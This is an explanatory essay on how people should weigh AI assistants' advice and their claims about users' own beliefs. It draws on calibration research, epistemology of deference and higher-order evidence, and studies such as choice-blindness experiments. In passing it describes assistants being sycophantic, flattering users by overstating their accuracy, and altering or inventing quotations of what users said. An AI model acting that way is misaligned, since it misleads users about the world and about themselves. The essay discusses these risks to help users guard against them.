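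If she replaced her view with the assistant's, she would give each of its answers a credence of 0.8. That is too low when she agrees with the answer, because those answers are right 92% of the time, and too high when she disagrees, because those are right only 57% of the time. Using these two figures instead of 80% lowers her Brier score from 0.16 to 0.13 and helps her decide which answers to check.

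Lackey suggests that a user could be right more often than an authority by deferring to it except when certain that it is wrong. Defenders of preemption can reply that if someone reliably spots an advisor's mistakes on certain questions, they are the better judge of those questions and the advisor is not an authority on them. The freelancer's 40 purchases are consistent with both views. She would have beaten the assistant's score by deferring to it only on the tax rules, but a defender of preemption can say that the assistant was an authority on those rules and not on what each purchase was for. This reply preserves the argument for preemption, but she then needs her own evidence to work out where the assistant's authority ends.

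Arnon Keren proposes suspending judgement on some of the disagreements. If the freelancer did this on all 35, she would hold 5 false beliefs instead of the 20 she would hold if she always deferred, but she would also give up 20 true ones. That might suit someone who can leave questions open, but she needs answers to file her tax return.

A popular objection to preemption is that full deference seems to require a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour if a trusted doctor says to. Zagzebski replies that the patient can be surer that the advice is wrong than that the doctor is a reliable guide to their health. Bayes' rule also supports doubting the advice. Suppose the patient thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that this dose is right, and that the doctor is 999 times as likely to recommend it if it is right as if it is wrong. After hearing the advice, the patient should think there is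 about a one-in-a-thousand chance that the dose is right.

Sometimes the user should give her own reasons no further weight. Suppose the freelancer has told the assistant that the train took her to a client, and the assistant has taken this into account. If she raises her credence again because of it, she counts the same fact twice. If she is sure that the assistant has all her evidence and weighs it better than she does, then by Bayes' rule she should adopt its credence.

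The user often knows something the advisor doesn't. Adam Elga suggests that the user should then believe what the advisor would believe if it had that evidence too. This can be hard to work out when the advisor is a human expert who isn't available, but a user can give a chatbot the missing fact. So the freelancer should tell her assistant what the journey was for, but not whether she thinks the ticket is deductible.

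### Why calibrated confidence may not be enough

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that even a sensible user who weighs an AI's well-calibrated confidence against their own can misjudge when to trust its advice.

Suppose the freelancer gains £25 by claiming a purchase that is deductible and loses £100 by claiming one that isn't. She should claim a purchase only if the chance that it is deductible is above 80%. For 200 purchases, she notes whether she feels doubtful or confident, and her assistant gives each purchase a 50% or 60% chance of being deductible. Each of the four combinations comes up 50 times.

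| | Assistant gives 50% | Assistant gives 60% | Share deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is doubtful | 5 of 50 deductible | 25 of 50 deductible | 30% |
| She is confident | 45 of 50 deductible | 35 of 50 deductible | 80% |
| Share deductible | 50% | 60% | |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated, and her own confidence is a good guide too. The best policy is to claim only when she is confident and the assistant gives 50%, which earns her 45 × £25 − 5 × £100 = £625. But anyone who claims those purchases would naturally also claim the ones the assistant gives 60%, which lose exactly £625. If she treats higher confidence as a better reason to claim, she can't do better than claiming nothing.

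This could happen if the assistant gives 50% to vague receipts, where she often knows what the purchase was for, and 60% to businesslike receipts that sometimes mislead them both. The assistant's figures are right on average, but not for the purchases she is confident about.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call users rational if they never become less willing to act when their own confidence or the AI's rises. This definition is narrow, because someone who had seen the whole table could reasonably follow a policy that breaks this rule. But few users will have such a table, and fewer would trust a pattern in it that looks like a mistake.

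They propose aligning the AI's confidence with the user's. The two are aligned if the chance that the claim is true never falls when one confidence rises and the other rises or stays the same. The table shows a misaligned case, where that chance falls from 90% to 70%. With perfect alignment, some policy that treats higher confidence as a better reason to act is the best overall. If alignment is slightly off, the loss compared with the best policy is at most proportional to the misalignment.

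One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence, a form of multicalibration. The freelancer's assistant would then report 10%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and she could safely claim whenever it reported more than 80%. This method needs her confidence as an input, which might lead a sycophantic chatbot to agree with her, though a fixed statistical correction avoids that risk. She could also make the correction herself by recording her confidence and the assistant's in her log, but she would need enough past cases for every combination of the two.

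*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested the idea with 703 people playing a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's confidence that the card was red, and could change their guess. Each correct guess earned a point worth £0.12, and each wrong guess lost a point.

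Three groups of about 100 people received advice from the same perfectly calibrated AI. The researchers varied the alignment between groups by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's figure suggested, and too many when it was less red. When their first guess was not the best one available, players in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group.

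However, the players in those groups also saw less misleading cards, which might account for some of the difference. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because it saw cards biased in the same way as the least aligned group, but the researchers corrected the AI's confidence using data from 302 other players. The correction nearly halved the largest misalignment, but players chose the best guess only about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for that gain was strong when players' first guess was good and weak when it was poor.

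Alignment may also make an AI easier to learn from. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a user who makes T decisions and finds out the truth after each one. The user's regret is their total loss compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. Let H be the number of confidence levels the user distinguishes and B the number the AI uses. Without alignment, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(H × B × T). With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps regret to the order of √(H × T × log T), which doesn't depend on B.

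This is because, with an unaligned AI, a person might have to learn separately what to do for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's. With 4 levels of confidence for herself and 100 for the AI, the freelancer would have 400 combinations to learn. If the two were aligned, she would need to learn only four thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence, and act when the AI's confidence was above the threshold. The researchers also ran their method on data from two earlier experiments, including the card game, and found that it could still help when alignment was imperfect. In those tests, an algorithm learned from people's past answers, so the results don't show that people themselves learn faster.

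### How far people actually move

Psychologists have long found in experiments that people give advice less weight than they should, a habit called egocentric discounting. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* accepts that participants would usually do better by giving advice more weight, but argues that the habit may still be reasonable. Advisors outside the laboratory can be careless or dishonest, and people may bring their caution about such advisors into the experiment.

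One of its experiments asked people to date events on a timeline, with advice from two advisors. A computer generated the advice in the same way for both, but participants learned that one advisor would always try to help and the other might sometimes mislead them. Even when they judged advice honest, they moved 67% of the way towards it if it came from the helpful advisor and 48% if it came from the other. The analysis included only 17 people, though an earlier run of the same design had given the same results.

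If the user's and the advisor's errors are independent and don't lean in either direction, the best weight on the advice is s²/(s² + a²), where s and a are the typical sizes of the user's and the advisor's errors. In this experiment, people's first estimates were off by about 19 years on average and the advice by about 8, so the best weight was roughly 85%. By that standard, participants gave even the trusted advisor too little weight. But they received no feedback in this part of the experiment, so they had little way of knowing how good the advice was.

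People sometimes prefer an advisor that shares their values but disagrees with their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons they cared about less. The second appealed to the values they cared about but recommended the opposite option. The third matched both their values and the option those values favoured. When asked which advisor they would consult, people chose the second 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

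That preference weakened when people considered using the advisors for new tasks, and they moved towards the advisor that matched both. The share who wanted no advisor rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an AI act on their behalf. The researchers inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have preferred the option that the "disagreeing" advisor recommended. Still, the result suggests that people will accept a challenge to their conclusion from an advisor that seems to share their values.

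The way an AI presents its answer also affects how much people's beliefs change. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. The paper distinguishes a belief switch, in which someone changes sides, from a belief shift, in which they become more or less convinced. The freelancer's move from 60% to 27% over her train ticket is both. A move from 90% to 69% is only a shift, and a study that recorded only final answers would miss it.

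Detailed responses with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but were less likely to make people change sides. A surprising number of people moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood what that position was.

The most persuasive answers are not necessarily the most accurate. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did. They also cite work by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot helped people reject conspiracy theories, so persuasive AI can also make beliefs more accurate. As with self-reports, a persuasive argument is evidence only if the AI would have had more trouble making an equally persuasive one for the opposite. The freelancer can test this by asking for the best case that her ticket is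 deductible in one new conversation and the best case that it isn't in another. If the two are equally convincing, she should go back to her 60% and look up the rule.

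## Being told what one believes

An AI assistant can make claims about its user as well as about tax rules and train tickets. Suppose Tom has spent several months discussing with an assistant whether to buy a flat, and one day it tells him, "You believe that prices will fall next year." Tom doesn't remember reaching that conclusion. He would defer to the assistant on many subjects, but he would normally expect to know more about his own beliefs than it does.

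### First-person authority

People usually take one another's word about what they believe. *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives the example of someone who says they think there is beer in the fridge. A friend might ask why they think so, but it would be almost pedantic to ask how they know they think it. Philosophers call this presumption in the speaker's favour first-person authority, and they disagree about what justifies it.

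The traditional justification for trusting people about their own minds is privileged access, the idea that they know them in an especially secure way, or in a way nobody else can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), few philosophers now think this makes people infallible. In its counterexample, Kate wrongly believes that she resents her mother because her therapist, whom she trusts, mistakenly told her so. A more modest view is that looking inward avoids some of the errors that affect sight and hearing.

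Others treat people's authority about their own beliefs as a social convention. On a view sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, anyone who answers "I believe it's raining" with "No, you don't" has misunderstood how such conversations work. Critics reply that the convention would be hard to explain if people didn't usually know what they believe.

The philosopher Richard Moran bases first-person authority on people's ability to make up their own minds, rather than on access or convention. If someone asks Tom whether he believes prices will fall, he thinks about interest rates and the number of new flats, just as he would if asked whether prices will fall. He doesn't search his mind for a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because Tom looks through the question about himself to the question about the world. In Moran's view, Tom makes up his mind by reaching a conclusion about prices,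 rather than treating that conclusion as a clue to what he believes. His authority is therefore more like a decision-maker's than a well-placed witness's.

Moran also imagines a person who can detect her own attitudes perfectly, as if by mind-reading. She might be certain that she feels betrayed by a friend, agree that he did nothing to betray her, and see no connection between the two. She would know about her feeling the way she might know about a stranger's. If Moran is right, even a flawless AI report about someone's beliefs could not replace that person's ability to make up their own mind.

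*The Puzzle of Transparency* quotes Moran's own statement of the main difficulty with this account. The weather and a person's beliefs about the weather are different subjects, so it is not obvious why thinking about one should reveal the other. Moran answers that people are entitled to treat the two questions as one if their beliefs respond to their reasoning. Sometimes they don't, as when a gambler concludes that he should quit but knows from experience that the conclusion won't last until evening. Moran accepts that if someone is known to keep changing their mind, others can fairly ask them to consider that record before they say what they believe.

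The assistant's remark therefore raises two questions for Tom. The first is what he has been assuming until now, which evidence from his past words and behaviour can answer. The second is what he thinks once he considers the market, which is for him to settle. If he concludes that prices will rise, he can say that he had been assuming they would fall. But he can't sensibly say, "I believe prices will fall, but they won't," even though both halves could be true. Philosophers call the oddity of such sentences Moore's paradox.

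### Doubts about introspection

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge is about why people make the choices they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson in which people said they preferred a product for its quality, when its position on the table seemed to have made the difference. But people can be wrong about why they prefer something and still be right that they prefer it. Wilson later accepted that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious. The experiments give Tom good reason to listen if the assistant suggests where his view came from, but little reason to let it overrule him about what his view is.

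Eric Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that reports about current experience are unreliable too. He suspects that people largely base them on their judgements about the world. He and the psychologist Russell Hurlburt studied one woman who carried a beeper and noted what she was thinking and feeling whenever it sounded. They sometimes disagreed about how accurate her reports were, and after long discussion they still disagreed about how far to trust introspection in general.

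This is hard to resolve partly because there is no agreed standard for checking introspection. Someone who doubts a person's account of their beliefs can look at their behaviour, but people also disagree about what behaviour shows. An AI system's inferences about people aren't an independent standard either, because researchers generally test them against what those people say.

### When outside evidence can win

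Outside evidence is strongest when the question is what someone said. If Tom insists that he has never predicted a crash, and a message he sent in March reads "I'd be mad to buy before the crash", the message proves that he did, but not that he still expects one.

Behaviour can also be evidence against what a person says. Suppose Tom says he expects prices to rise, and sincere statements like his are right 95% of the time. The odds that he is actually assuming a fall are then 1 to 19. He has also cancelled a viewing, which is three times as likely if he is assuming a fall as if he is assuming a rise. That changes the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%, so Tom is still probably right about his own belief. With three independent signs of that strength, the odds would be 27 to 19, or about 59%, and an assistant that told him he was assuming a fall would probably be right.

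The three signs count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If Tom cancelled the viewing, ignored the estate agent and put off seeing his bank because of one busy month at work, the three together are hardly stronger evidence than one alone. An assistant that knows about the cancelled viewing but not the busy month will tend to read too much into the cancellation.

A pattern across many answers can show something that no single answer does. Suppose Tom has made 30 forecasts about local house prices, and in 24 of them he gave prices more than a 50% chance of falling. The forecasts suggest that he is pessimistic about the market, even if he thinks he has no view. This is hard for him to notice because he made them one at a time over several months, but an assistant can count them in seconds. The count doesn't show that he is biased, since the market may have been weak.

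An assistant that tells Tom "You said in March that you'd be mad to buy before the crash" is reporting his words, and he can check the report by finding the message. "You believe that prices will fall" is an inference, which assumes that he meant what he wrote, wasn't repeating his brother's opinion and hasn't changed his mind since. The assistant may state both with equal confidence, but the inference can be wrong even if every quotation behind it is accurate.

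### Predicting what people will say

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the largest direct test of such inferences. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on social issues. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and answered them again two weeks later. The researchers gave a model information about each person, told it to imitate them, and compared its answers with the person's first set. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

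| Source of the prediction | Matches the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the fullest information, the model came within seven points of people's own consistency. But always guessing the most common answer would have matched 59.3% of answers, so much of the model's success required no knowledge of the individual. Adding age, race, politics and similar details raised that figure by only about one point. If an assistant tells Tom that he believes something most people in his position believe, it may well be right without knowing anything else about him.

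Readers may know the 85% figure from the original version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by people's own consistency, not the share of answers the simulations got right. The same division with the current figures gives about 92% for simulations given the fullest information, but it also gives about 75% for always guessing the most common answer.

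The model must have inferred much of what it got right. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that substantially overlapped with the interview. Of the questions that remained, participants had directly stated the answer to about one in ten in their interviews, and had given some basis for inferring the answer to about another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work. For the other half, the model had to rely on general knowledge about people.

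The extra information did not help the model predict what people did with money. Participants played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Simulations given the most information missed these choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for simulations based only on demographic details and 0.28 for predicting the average choice every time. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. A system may therefore be fairly good at predicting what Tom would say about the housing market and much worse at predicting whether he would buy.

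### Inferring a belief from a request

An assistant usually has to infer what people believe from what they ask for. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 390 invented users, each of whom made a request based on a mistaken belief. In one example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment, so doing as he asks won't fix the error.

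The researchers asked models what each user believed, and another model scored the answers out of 100 against a checklist. When GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were given only the user's request, they scored from about 35 to 73, depending on the model and the subject. After ten turns of conversation, they scored between 69 and 75 on software and cultural misunderstandings, but between 59 and 67 on education and personal preferences. Ruan and colleagues suggest that beliefs about the last two subjects are more individual, and so harder to infer from limited evidence.

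A model wrote the users' beliefs, so an inference counted as right if it matched what that model had made up. This may be easier than inferring what a real person believes. Every user also had a mistaken belief, so the scores don't measure how often an assistant would attribute a mistake to someone who hadn't made one.

Models don't always use what they can infer. When the prompt told GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the user's beliefs before proposing a solution, its solutions scored 13 points higher on average. Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and AI coding assistants. About 47% of the users' instructions were incomplete or wrong for the task, and the assistants recognised this and adapted in only 19% of those cases.

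Models have improved at keeping track of what other people believe. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports on a test that gives credit only if a model answers several versions of the same question correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, with 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. Models still often get someone's belief right when a question is worded one way and wrong when it is worded another.

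### When the user's belief is false

A system can also misreport a belief that the user has just stated. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can tell belief from knowledge and fact. One task gives the model a sentence such as "I believe that X" and asks, "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not X is true.

The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the newer models, from GPT-4o onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. The drop was only 1.6% when the belief belonged to someone else, as in "Mary believes that X". IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse* gives the newer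 models' accuracy on false beliefs as 62% when stated in the first person and 95% in the third.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person task with ten open-weight models, using 500 true claims, 500 false ones and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims. The five largest models did well when users stated confidence of up to 80%, but when the user was "100% confident" of something false, their accuracy fell by 18 to 48 points.

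Nguyen and Salim think the models answer whether X is true when asked whether the user believes X. In 43% of the written reasoning they sampled, the models mainly checked the claim. On false claims, the models were right 25% of the time when they did this and 76% when they didn't. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that either forbade or required it. For "believe" and three similar expressions, forbidding fact-checking raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, while requiring it lowered accuracy to 37%. The models could usually report the belief when the instruction made the task clear.

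So Tom should first ask, "What have I said about house prices? Don't assess whether it's true." He should then ask separately whether it is true, because an assistant that never corrected him would be a poor advisor. Nguyen and Salim tested only single exchanges and no closed frontier models, so it is unclear how long the instruction keeps working in a conversation or how much the most capable assistants need it.

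These models misdescribed what the user believed to make it fit the facts. Sycophancy is a different error, in which an assistant changes what it says about the world to suit the user.

### How readily people accept false reports

Experiments on what psychologists call choice blindness suggest that Tom often wouldn't notice if the assistant got his beliefs wrong. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), 160 people rated how far they agreed with statements about moral principles or current issues. The researchers then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on the form and left the ratings in place. When participants were asked to discuss their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

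The effect can last at least a week. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues secretly altered some of the answers that 140 people gave to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had been asked to give reasons for the altered answers. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result.

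People also defer to machines about their feelings. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Hollis, Pekurovsky and colleagues gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measured the electrical activity of their skin. The system labelled the measurement "stress" for some people, "alertness" for others and "engagement" for the rest. The label strongly influenced how people judged their emotions, and some overrode their own judgement because they thought the system had information they lacked about their feelings.

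People can accept a description of themselves that wasn't written about them. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed each of them what appeared to be an individual result. Every student received the same description, made up of general statements that fit almost anyone. On average, the students rated its accuracy 4.26 out of 5.

None of these experiments used a chatbot. In the two on choice blindness, people thought they were looking at their own answers, so they had less reason to be suspicious than someone reading an AI's opinion. But an assistant that has read months of someone's messages may seem to have even better information than a skin sensor.

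### Why agreeing is weak confirmation

Suppose 70% of the assistant's claims about Tom's beliefs are right. Tom agrees with 95% of the true claims, but he also accepts half of the false ones, much like the participants in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. His agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and raises the chance that a claim is right from 70% to only about 82%. If he accepted just 5% of the false claims, his agreement would raise it to about 98%.

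An assistant's report of what someone believes can also produce that belief. Tom reads that he expects prices to fall, thinks of a few reasons why they might, and ends up expecting a fall. When he now says "Yes, that's what I think", he is telling the truth, but the assistant may still have been wrong when it made the claim. Kate, by contrast, came to believe that she resented her mother without actually resenting her.

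On Moran's account, Tom does nothing wrong by forming a new belief as he thinks about the housing market. But if he looked only for reasons that fitted the report, he has not really considered the question. He may also trust the new belief too much because he mistakes it for a view he has held for months, when he formed it only after the assistant's message.

The simplest protection is for Tom to write down his view before he reads the assistant's. "30% chance of a fall next year, because few new flats are being built" is enough. If the assistant then says that Tom expects a fall, he can compare that with a note the assistant's answer couldn't have influenced. The note keeps him from misremembering what he thought that morning, but it doesn't prove the assistant wrong, because he may have been acting on a different assumption.

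He should also ask for the exact words behind the claim, with dates, and for anything he said that points the other way. He should then look for the original messages, since the assistant may have altered or invented the quotations. The participants in the choice blindness experiments were also looking at what seemed to be their own records. In the original messages, he can check whether he was stating a view, repeating someone else's or exploring a possibility. If the assistant keeps the only copy of his forecasts, he should make another.

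Tom can test whether the claim is specifically about him. He can open a new conversation with the assistant's memory switched off, say only how old he is, what his job is and that he is thinking of buying a flat, and ask what such a person probably believes about prices. If the answer is the same, the original claim may have little to do with anything he said.

Until Tom has made these checks, he should avoid explaining why he holds the belief. An assistant may well ask, "What makes you think prices will fall?" In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, answering such questions shifted people's attitudes further towards positions they had never taken. Tom would do better to list the reasons for and against a fall, and then decide what he thinks.

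## Being told that one's beliefs are unreliable or inconsistent

An assistant that correctly describes what Tom believes may also tell him that he shouldn't be so sure of it. It may point out that his forecasts often fail, that some of his views can't all be true, or that he picked up an opinion from his parents. These remarks are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well someone has judged their evidence rather than about the question itself, in this case house prices. Philosophers disagree about how such evidence should affect the belief it concerns.

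### The pilot who may be short of oxygen

The usual example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* retells, is about a pilot called Aisha. She is flying a small, unpressurised plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps make one answer 99% likely, but she has to work out which. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she notices that she is high enough that she may have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get the right answer only half the time.

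The altitude has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank. A colleague on the ground with the same readings could trust the same calculation, because the doubt is only about Aisha's reasoning. She would have just as much reason to doubt herself if she had concluded that she was short of fuel.

One option is for Aisha to keep her belief and go on trusting her calculation. The readings do support it, and learning her altitude hasn't changed them. If she got the answer right, doubt can only move her away from the truth. Declan Smithies defends this response for ideal reasoners, who would never be mistaken about what their evidence supports. The problem is that the response is dogmatic. Aisha could argue that the readings show she has enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that her reasoning must therefore be sound. A pilot with severe hypoxia could argue the same way, so it would be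 reckless to rely on that argument when deciding to fly out over the Pacific.

She could instead lower her confidence to about 50%. Many philosophers who favour this think she has to set the calculation aside, since she can't use the reasoning in doubt to show that it is reliable. One objection is that she gives up a belief her evidence supports. If the readings guaranteed that she had enough fuel, they still guarantee it after she looks at the altimeter. Thomas Kelly also objects that this makes it too easy to be rational, because someone who botched the calculation can end up at the same 50% as someone who did it perfectly. David Christensen replies that the second person is still more rational, because they did every step properly.

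Aisha could instead stay confident that she has enough fuel while doubting that her readings support it. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio is among those who think this can be rational. Aisha would base her belief about the fuel on the gauges and her belief about her reasoning on the altitude. But she would have to accept something like "I have enough fuel, though my evidence may well not show it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Sophie Horowitz's objection that Aisha could explain being right only as luck. She could also count her answer as correct on each flight simply because she still believed it, and her perfect record would then seem to prove that altitude never affects her.

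Christensen thinks Aisha faces two genuine requirements and can't meet both, but that lowering her confidence is still the best she can do. Miriam Schoenfield's explanation of the conflict fits a user's position well. Someone who has to leave home at 10:30 but always runs late does better planning to leave at 10:00. In the same way, "believe what the readings support" is the best plan for someone who will carry it out perfectly, but not for someone who may be impaired. Horowitz objects that the best plan may differ from person to person, so Schoenfield's explanation can't justify lowering one's confidence in general. This objection matters less to a user who has a record of their own mistakes to plan around.

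Aisha can also look for better evidence. She could measure her blood oxygen with a sensor on her finger, or radio the readings to someone on the ground and ask them to do the calculation.

### Matching confidence to a record

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, gives a general rule for how far to move, known as recalibration. Let P(q) be a person's credence in a claim q, and let PR be the objective probability, which a record of similar cases can help to estimate. The vertical bar means "given that". The rule is:

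P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

In words, someone who has credence x in a claim, and who believes that claims they hold at x prove true at rate y, should have credence y in it. The argument has two steps:

1. The person believes that their credence is x, and that when it is x the claim has an objective probability of y. Together, these imply that the claim's objective probability is y.
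2. People's credences should match what they take the objective probabilities to be. Someone who thinks a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle.

Recalibration can also raise a credence. If the things someone calls 60% likely happen 75% of the time, they should raise that estimate to 75%. Their original judgement still matters, because it determines which part of their track record applies. Many people are overconfident when they feel sure and underconfident when they don't.

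The rule conflicts with a principle that many philosophers have found obvious, which is that people should never disapprove of their own current credences. Christensen calls it Self-Respect:

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

Roush thinks it seems obvious because people confuse two versions of it. She accepts the weaker version, which holds that noticing one's credence is 0.9 is not, by itself, a reason to change it. The stronger version holds that the credence should stay at 0.9 whatever else one believes about one's reliability. Her counterexample is an eyewitness who is 95% sure that John is the murderer, then learns of research showing that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The research gives the witness a reason to be less sure, which merely noticing how sure she was would not.

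Self-Respect does follow from the laws of probability for anyone who knows their own credences perfectly. Roush replies that a rational person can be unsure of what they believe, just as they can be unsure of any other fact. Her rule is coherent as long as the person has some doubt, however slight, about either their credence or their record, and anyone working from a real log will have some doubt about both.

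Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re‐Calibration*, extends the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are. In her version of the pilot's case, the pilot is 99% sure that she has enough fuel and thinks there is a 50% chance that hypoxia has made her unreliable. If it hasn't, her 99% stands. If it has, she doesn't know how far off she is or in which direction, so she uses 50%. Her new credence is the weighted average:

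0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.745

Aisha should lower her confidence to 50%, because she knows that all pilots at her altitude, with or without hypoxia, are right only half the time.

### Solving the case of the 200 forecasts

Of the 200 forecasts in the log, 60 were made at 90% confidence, and 42 of those came true, which matches the 70% the assistant reported to the user. The user has now forecast, again at 90% confidence, that a supplier will miss a deadline.

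Bad luck alone is very unlikely to explain the user's record. If forecasts like these came true 90% of the time, 42 or fewer successes out of 60 would happen about once in 70,000 tries. Starting from a uniform prior, there is a 95% chance that the user's true rate is between about 57% and 80%. The evidence of overconfidence would be much weaker if 15 of the 18 failures came from one wrong guess about an election.

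If the user were certain of the assistant's report, they should move to 70%. Suppose instead that they give it a 0.8 chance of being right and would otherwise keep their 90%. Roush's weighted average then gives:

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.74

A ticket that pays £10 if the supplier is late is therefore worth about £7.40 to them, not £9.

The 0.90 in the second half of the sum is generous because it assumes that the user is perfectly calibrated if the assistant is wrong. An assistant that flatters its users might instead have overstated the user's accuracy. If the user thinks the true rate is more likely to be 60% when the report is wrong, the answer is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.68. Recounting the 60 forecasts would remove most of this uncertainty.

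The answer also depends on which past forecasts resemble the new one. Suppose 20 of the 60 forecasts were about the user's work, and 18 of those came true, compared with 24 of the other 40.

| Past forecasts at 90% | Came true | Rate | New credence, with 0.8 on the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.74 |
| About work | 18 of 20 | 90% | 0.90 |
| About anything else | 24 of 40 | 60% | 0.66 |

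The forecast about the supplier belongs with the work forecasts, so the user can keep their 90%. Roush recommends using the most specific class that has data and that the person has reason to think is relevant. With only 20 work forecasts, though, the 95% range for their accuracy is about 70% to 97%, so the user may still be somewhat overconfident about work.

Having thought especially hard about this forecast is a good reason to stay at 90% only if such forecasts have done better in the log. If the user had marked the forecasts they double-checked, and 27 of 30 had come true, then double-checking the new forecast would put it in a group with a better record. Without such a record, the feeling of having checked is no more help than Aisha's feeling of being clear-headed.

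### Why the correction applies only once

After moving from 90% to 70%, the user might look up how often their 70% forecasts come true and find that 55% do. Should they move to 55%, then look up their record at 55%, and so on?

The user shouldn't correct the forecast a second time, because the 70% group contains forecasts where they weighed the evidence and arrived at 70%, while here they arrived at 90% and corrected it. To make a second correction, they would need a record of forecasts that started at 90% and ended at 70%, which they don't have yet. The best available estimate for such forecasts is still 42 out of 60.

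Roush compares this with ordinary evidence, which people use to update a belief once, not each time they remember it. The classes also get narrower with every correction, so she expects the evidence to run out very early, perhaps typically after the first step. In her view, chronic self-doubters wrongly assume that each new doubt repeats the same question. They are now doubting the reliability of a judgement they have already corrected, and they usually have no evidence about that.

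A user can also apply the correction twice by accident. If they tell the assistant "70%" without saying they have already adjusted it, the assistant may lower it again. Once they know they are overconfident, they may also start to say 75% where they would once have said 90%, and the old record doesn't show how often those new 75% forecasts come true. Writing down the number before and after the correction avoids both problems, and eventually lets them judge whether the correction was right.

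### Believing oneself reliably wrong

A track record can show worse problems than overconfidence. Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. A compass that points in random directions is unreliable, while one that always points south is anti-reliable. The second compass is still very useful to anyone who knows it points south, because they can find north by reversing it.

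Suppose Tom is 90% sure that prices will fall. The assistant tells him that when he is this sure about house prices, he is wrong three times out of four. Egan and Elga argue that he can't coherently accept this about his present belief and also stay confident:

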